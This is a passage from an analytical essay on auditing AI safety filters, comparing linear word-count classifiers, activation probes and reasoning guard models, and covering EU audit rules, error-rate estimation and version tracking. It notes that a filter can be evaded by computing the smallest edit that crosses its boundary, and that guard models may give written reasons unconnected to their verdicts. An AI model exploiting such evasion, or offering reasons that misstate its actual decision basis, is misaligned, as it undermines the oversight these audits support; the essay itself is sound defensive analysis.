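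Reading 20,000 weights at five seconds each takes 28 hours, so an auditor will probably read only the top few hundred and can miss small weights that add up to a large score. If an AI answer contains 200 different ordinary words with weights of 0.02 each, they add 4.0 to the score, nearly twice as much as "bomb" does in the toy filter. Small weights have more chances to add up in long answers, so this problem is likely to matter more for output filters than for prompt filters. The auditor can guard against it by also checking how much each word contributed to the score in texts that the filter wrongly flagged.

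A developer can shorten the list of terms, but the filter loses some accuracy. Majhi and colleagues cut theirs from 20,000 terms to 100, which lowered F1 by 6.6 points on familiar sources. Many operators would probably reject that trade-off for their only filter, but it looks better for the first stage of a cascade that passes doubtful cases to a later stage.

Splitting a filter into local models gives an auditor more weights to examine. If someone built a safety filter from 13 linear classifiers with 20,000 features each, one per cluster as in the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, an auditor would have to examine 260,000 weights, plus another 260,000 numbers for the cluster centres, which are used to choose the classifier for each text. The same word could count as evidence of harm in one cluster and of harmlessness in another.

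The smallest change would also be harder to find. Adding a word can move a text into another cluster, where all its words have different weights, so its score can jump. Sorting by importance works only if each change has a fixed effect on a single score. Here the auditor has to track the score and the distances to 13 centres, and a change that helps with one may hurt with another.

Majumder and colleagues trained their SVMs on sums of word2vec vectors. If the kernel was linear, the argument about fastText also applies here, and each SVM reduces to one number per word.

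### What can be read from a probe

A linear probe has a list of weights too, but each weight applies to an activation, an unnamed number inside a language model. Fomin notes that a single activation usually mixes several unrelated concepts. An auditor who sees that activation 2,113 has a weight of 0.8 learns nothing about which texts the probe will flag.

If a probe averages over tokens, an auditor can calculate each token's share of the final score exactly, as w·xⱼ/n, and see where in an answer the score is high. This helps find the suspicious passage in a long text, but it doesn't explain what made the passage suspicious, because the activations at each token also depend on everything before it.

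The smallest change to the activations that would flip the filter's decision is easy to calculate as well, since the distance to the boundary is |z| / ‖w‖. But there may be no text a user could write that produces the changed activations. To find the smallest change to the text, the auditor has to search through the language model, so this question belongs in the right-hand column of the table by Barceló and colleagues, even though the final step is linear.

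Fomin tried to make a probe readable by training it on features from a sparse autoencoder, the network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero numbers. People can try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature's contribution to the score is zⱼ × wⱼ, where zⱼ is its value. To keep shortcut features out of the explanations, Fomin multiplied this by rⱼ, the retention described earlier:

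weighted contribution = zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ

When each feature's contribution is multiplied by its retention, a feature that contributes 2.0 with a retention of 0.03 scores 0.06, while one that contributes 0.8 with a retention of 0.95 scores 0.76. In a test on 1,000 prompts, this weighting changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and their replacements averaged 0.990.

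That difference is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because multiplying by rⱼ pushes down features with a low rⱼ either way. Fomin did not test whether people find the explanations more useful, leaving that to future work.

A more basic objection is that the filter doesn't use rⱼ when it makes a decision. If a prompt was blocked mainly because it was formatted like one of the training datasets, the weighted explanation hides that reason and shows a more respectable-sounding one instead. The weighted contributions also don't add up to the score. An auditor would be better served by the original contributions with each feature's retention listed beside them.

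The readable features also reduced accuracy on one of the two models. On datasets left out of training, the Llama probe's AUC fell from 0.912 with ordinary activations to 0.838 with sparse-autoencoder features. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.5%, although a good part of that drop came from one large dataset of prompt injections, on which accuracy fell from 63.1% to 26.1%. On Gemma, the sparse-autoencoder features were more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the activations. Fomin cites earlier work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse-autoencoder probes did worse in 98% of settings, so Gemma may be the exception.

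Even when a filter built on the Llama autoencoder is accurate, it has 131,072 features to inspect, over six times as many as the 20,000-term word filter. Only a few are active at any one token, which keeps individual explanations short. But someone has to name the features, which isn't necessary with words, and the names are guesses about what the network has learned.

### Whether readable models help people

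Researchers have disagreed for years about whether linear models are really easy to interpret. In the best-known case for interpretable models, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. Rudin also argues that interpretable models often sacrifice little or no accuracy.

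The first argument applies well to safety filters. A word's contribution in a linear filter is part of the calculation that produced the decision, while a language model's stated reason for a block may have little to do with what caused it. The second argument applies less well, because Rudin was thinking mainly of tables of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences. Word counts describe a text much less well than those features describe a defendant. The word-count filters of Majhi and colleagues caught far fewer attacks than the deep ones on text from sources not used in training.

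In 2016, Zachary Lipton questioned whether linear models deserve their reputation for being easy to interpret. A person can't hold thousands of weights in mind, so a large linear model may be no easier to follow than a small network. Developers also often have to process the features heavily before a linear model can compete with a deep one, which makes the features harder to understand. Linear probes are an extreme case, because a language model does the processing. Lipton also warned that a feature's weight can change greatly when developers add or remove other features.

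Suppressor variables have become a standard objection to Rudin's position. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites Rudin among those who hold that linear models are easy to interpret, and argues that examples of suppressor variables refute this. In a paper revised in April 2026, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues extend the objection to interpretable models in general, arguing that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. But they accept that models with few features leave less to investigate.

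I think "refute" is too strong for safety filters. The examples show that the weights don't reveal which words are associated with harm. But the weights still describe how the filter will behave just as accurately, and an auditor also needs to know that.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people notice more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a model with few features and visible weights were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

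Haufe, Wilming and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations didn't improve how well people and AI systems performed together. In one, people tended to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Most of these participants were not auditors. They made one estimate after another, whereas an auditor can spend days on a single filter and use software to search its weights. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that moderators who review individual blocks will catch more errors if they are shown the weights. It would be better for them to judge the text before seeing the contributions.

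Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on safety filters. Researchers could plant a fault like the football one in a word-count filter, give some auditors its weights, let others only test it, and measure how long each group takes to find the fault.

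## What an outside audit of a safety filter needs

Finding a strange weight is a small part of auditing a safety filter. An outside auditor must answer six questions before vouching for the filter, and only two of them are much easier to answer if the filter is linear.

| What the auditor must establish | Does a linear filter make it easier? |
|---|---|
| How often the filter errs at the threshold in use | Hardly |
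| Whether it treats groups and languages equally | Somewhat, if it uses word counts |
| Whether it follows the written policy | No |
| How much effort it takes to evade | Hardly |
| What changed between versions | Yes |
| Whether someone can reproduce past decisions | Yes, though access to the filter matters more |

### What the rules ask for

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closest to legally requiring audits of safety filters. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these figures down by official language and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

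*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) points out that the Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy, correct labels or dataset to use. The choice of measure matters when harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, while the word-count SVM of Majhi and colleagues would be about 96.5% accurate.

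The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a platform to give its auditor access to data, staff, algorithmic systems and testing environments, and to explain how its algorithms work together. Suggested tests include independently reproducing the platform's accuracy figures and attacking the live system. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls, but they must test the algorithms themselves only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary.

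None of this requires a model that a person can read. A platform with a deep filter could comply by explaining the filter and letting the auditor test it.

The independence rules may make it hard to find an auditor. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, excludes organisations that have provided related non-audit services. The European Commission says these include even one-off tests of a moderation system for the company's internal use. So a firm that recently tested a company's filter may be unable to audit it, and few other firms may know how.

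Platforms must publish the audit report three months after the audit ends, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, but they can leave confidential information out of the public version. The duty covers only very large platforms and search engines. The regulation mentions chat functions based on language models, but only where one of these services deploys them.

For AI developers more generally, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Its safety chapter lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard and calls for safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. It doesn't call for a readable filter either.

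The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then collect evidence that the safeguards work. It also recommends that outside experts gather or assess that evidence, and that developers plan regular reassessments because people find new jailbreaks.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start a month before the standards exist. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies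 also set a January date for board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The controls in the White House statement are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, not from producing harmful text, so these auditors may not examine safety filters. If they do, they will have few standards to judge them by. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, and recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including false positive rates on harmless prompts.

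### Error rates

An auditor has to test any filter on real text, because its weights don't show how often it will make mistakes on what users write. Using a linear filter saves little money on running the test. At the prices given earlier, scoring 96,000 harmless conversations costs about 2 cents with the word-count SVM and $1.30 with Gemma-2B. Paying people to read the flagged conversations costs far more, and that cost doesn't depend on whether the filter is linear.

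Misses are harder to count, since nearly everything a filter passes is harmless. An auditor can save work by reading mostly exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a filter passes a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and eight of the ten are among the 10,000 that scored highest. An auditor who reads 2,000 of those 10,000 at random should find one or two harmful exchanges, but would probably find none in a random 2,000 from the whole million.

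But this method won't find the two harmful exchanges with low scores. This is a particular problem for word-count filters, which classified many attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless with high confidence.

Running a second filter on the same traffic can help to estimate what the first one misses. If people confirm that the first filter caught 80 harmful exchanges, the second caught 60, and 48 were the same, then the second caught 60% of those the first had caught. If it catches the same share of all harmful exchanges, there are about

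80 × 60 / 48 = 100

in total, and the first filter missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is too low if both filters catch the same obvious cases, so the auditor should choose two filters that make different errors. A linear filter could be useful here even to an auditor checking a deep one.

The auditor also has to choose the texts. Under the EU regulation, auditors select their samples without interference from the platform and justify the sample size in their report. Before they begin, they must set a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change their conclusion. This threshold serves the same purpose as the margins in a test for a match.

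### Groups and languages

An auditor can measure some kinds of unequal treatment exactly in a word-count filter. Suppose the filter has yes-or-no features for single words, with a weight of 0.6 for "Muslim" and 0.1 for "Christian", and blocks texts that score above 0. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" then adds 0.5 to the score of any text that doesn't already contain "Muslim". This would newly block only texts that scored between −0.5 and 0, so the auditor can count them from stored scores. With a deep filter, the auditor would have to score every changed text again.

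Whatever the type of filter, auditors need labelled texts from each group to measure whether it makes more mistakes on one group's writing than on another's. Swapping words can't show this, because people in different groups may also use different slang or discuss different subjects. The European Commission tells auditors to consider groups such as minors and minorities when they choose their samples.

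Testing the EU's 24 official languages with 96,000 harmless items each would also take about 2.3 million items. For a word-count filter, the auditor can first check, without labeling any text, what share of the words in each language have a weight. If most words in Maltese messages have none, the filter is unlikely to work in Maltese. A high share doesn't prove that the filter works, because the weights may be wrong.

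Developers sometimes report a filter's multilingual results on a task other than filtering. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores in 14 languages for the company's policy-reading filter. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. But the test consisted of exam questions in a chat setting, and OpenAI notes that it doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content. The gap is a good reason to measure the filter's error rate in Yoruba directly.

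### The written policy

A linear filter learns the policy only from labelled examples, so an auditor has to start with the labels. People who know the policy can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the auditor can measure how often the new labels differ from the originals. The auditor should then test the filter on pairs of texts, one just inside and one just outside each rule.

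A filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the policy as input, allows a more direct test. The auditor can delete a rule and check whether texts that only this rule prohibited now pass. If the model still blocks them, it is using a criterion for harm that isn't in the edited policy. The auditor can't test a linear filter this way because it doesn't take the policy as input.

Giving a model the policy doesn't ensure that it applies the policy correctly, however. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them:

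| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The 46.3% in the first column looks worse than it is. With five policies and independent errors, it would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't work out the real figure. OpenAI suggests that developers may prefer dedicated classifiers for more complex risks, since these can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it doesn't say whether any of them were linear.

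### Written reasons as evidence

gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and OpenAI suggests that developers read this to understand its decisions. Such a text can mention context and point to a particular rule, which a list of word weights can't do. But the reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

OpenAI's technical report warns that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinations, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. OpenAI didn't directly train the model to make its reasons look better. That was probably wise, because such training might teach it to write convincing reasons whether or not they affect its verdict.

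*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tests whether reasoning helps smaller guard models. Na trained a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write its reasons before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasons and 81.42 without. In another test, Na had a reasoning guard write its reasons several times for each text, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of texts. A linear probe on the model's activations gave a probability of harm of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end.

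Na concludes that the model has mostly decided before it writes the reasons. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because reasoning that did determine the verdict could still reach the same answer 95% of the time, especially on easy texts. The guards also had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, so gpt-oss-safeguard may behave differently.

An auditor gets stronger evidence by changing the model's written reasons. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and causally influences what follows. An auditor could insert an argument that a harmful text is harmless and see whether the verdict changes. If the model ignores the argument and still blocks the text, its written reasons probably have little influence. The auditor needs to be able to edit the reasoning for this test, which is possible with a downloadable model like gpt-oss-safeguard.

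Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that guard models may identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the text safe, or give reasons to allow a text and then block it. An auditor can look for such contradictions without special access.

Wang, Chu and colleagues trained a model to be more consistent, which also improved its F1 slightly. They made the training examples by giving another model the correct verdicts and having it write supporting reasons. Training on these examples may teach a guard to justify its verdicts well, but it doesn't show that the guard uses those reasons to decide. They scored consistency with automated evaluators and say that more human checking would strengthen the results.

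Na suggests reducing computation by having a fast classifier make the decision and another model write an explanation only when someone asks for an audit trail. That explanation could help a moderator judge whether a block was justified, but it would be very weak evidence of why the classifier blocked the text, because a different model wrote it afterwards.

### Evasion

Using a linear filter doesn't make it much easier to measure how well the filter withstands attackers. An auditor can calculate the smallest change that gets a text past a linear filter based on word counts, but the result is more likely to confirm that the filter is weak than to show that it is strong. It also doesn't show whether an attacker who made that change would still get a useful answer from the AI system.

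People therefore need to attack the whole system, using the model and settings that customers get. The AI Security Institute accepts several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming, tests on stored attacks and automated attacks. Developers can test their safeguards together or one at a time. For a cascade, an auditor should do both, to measure how much protection the whole system gives and to find which stage let an attack through.

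The auditor should report how much time and skill the attackers had and what they knew about the filter. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no jailbreaks found" came from an afternoon's work or from thousands of hours.

### Changes between versions

A company can change its filter the day after an audit. Anthropic retrained one of Fable 5's filters within weeks of releasing the model, so an annual audit could describe a filter that customers no longer use.

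For a linear filter, an auditor can calculate exactly what an update did. If the old version has weights w and constant b, and the new one has w′ and b′, the score of a text changes by

z′ − z = (w′ − w)·x + (b′ − b)

as long as the features stay the same. Suppose the developer of the toy filter changes the weight of "bath" from −1.8 to −0.9. Every text that mentions a bath then scores 0.9 higher, and all other scores stay the same. "Bath bomb recipe" goes from −0.3 to +0.6, so the filter now blocks it.

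Real updates usually change thousands of weights slightly, which makes a list of the changes less helpful. The auditor can instead run the old and new versions on the same traffic and read the exchanges on which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.02% of a million exchanges, the auditor has 200 to read. This also works for deep filters, but it covers only the exchanges the auditor has. With a linear filter, the auditor can also work out which words would cause disagreements in future exchanges.

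Linear filters have a further advantage if the auditor has the training data. An auditor who refits a logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights should get almost the same weights as the developer, not just the same loss. A large difference would mean that the developer's account of the data or settings is wrong, or that training stopped too early. The auditor can also remove a suspicious data source and retrain in minutes to see what it contributed.

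Retraining a deep filter can't confirm its origin as precisely, because different random starting points lead to different weights, but the auditor can still compare the scores. Na trained a 395-million-parameter encoder three times and got an average F1 of 82.90, with a standard deviation of 0.26. An encoder of this size takes much less compute to retrain than a guard model with billions of parameters, so it may be a reasonable compromise for an operator who needs more accuracy than word counts provide.

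Linear probes keep only some of these advantages, because their weights suit only one version of the guarded model, and Anthropic's weighted loss makes retraining less likely to reproduce a probe exactly.

Some filters, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, take a written policy as input. OpenAI can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and an auditor can read the edits in ordinary language. But a one-word edit can change many decisions while the model's weights stay the same, so the company has to keep every version of both the policy and the model.

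For any type of filter, the auditor must also confirm that the version tested is the one in use. A developer can record a cryptographic hash of the filter file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The threshold and the code that prepares the text need hashes too. The European Commission counts errors in a testing environment as misstatements by the platform, so a company can't excuse giving the auditor the wrong version by calling it a mistake.

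### Reproducing past decisions

Suppose a user complains in December about a message that a filter blocked in March. To check the decision, the auditor needs the message and the exact version of the filter that blocked it.

Storage isn't a strong reason to prefer linear filters, because most companies can afford to keep old versions of either kind. A word-count filter's 20,000 weights take up about 80 kilobytes, plus the word list and the text-processing code. Gemma-2B takes up about 5 gigabytes, so a year of weekly versions would need about 260 gigabytes.

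A better reason to use a word-count filter is that rerunning it gives the same score, apart from negligible rounding. A deep filter can give slightly different scores on different hardware, although this changes the verdict only for texts very close to the threshold. Filters that write out their reasoning using random sampling are less consistent. If 5% of verdicts changed on a rerun, as in Na's test, an audit of 10,000 past decisions would get a different result for about 500. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which has fewer difficult texts than a benchmark. An operator can also make verdicts more consistent by turning off random sampling.

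Rerunning a reasoning filter on a year of traffic could also take a great deal of computation. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computation in some launches. An auditor would have to rescore only a sample, but could rescore all the traffic with the word-count SVM.

Reruns also raise a privacy problem, because someone has to keep users' conversations. The operator of a word-count filter could store only the word counts, which are enough to recompute the score. But the counts can still reveal a lot about a conversation, and the auditor would need the full text to judge whether the decision was right.

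All of this depends on someone having the filter. Perspective API, the toxicity scoring service, will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, is offering no direct help with moving to another service (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the measurement tools that researchers rely on.

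Researchers who use the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues will still have the labels from Perspective, but they won't be able to run a reworded sentence through the service to find out why a label looks wrong.

Outsiders can't rerun Perspective because they could only send it texts and receive scores, not because it uses neural networks. If it had been a linear filter with known features, someone could have worked out its weights from those scores before it closed. Anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard, however, can keep running it on suitable hardware even if OpenAI stops supporting it.
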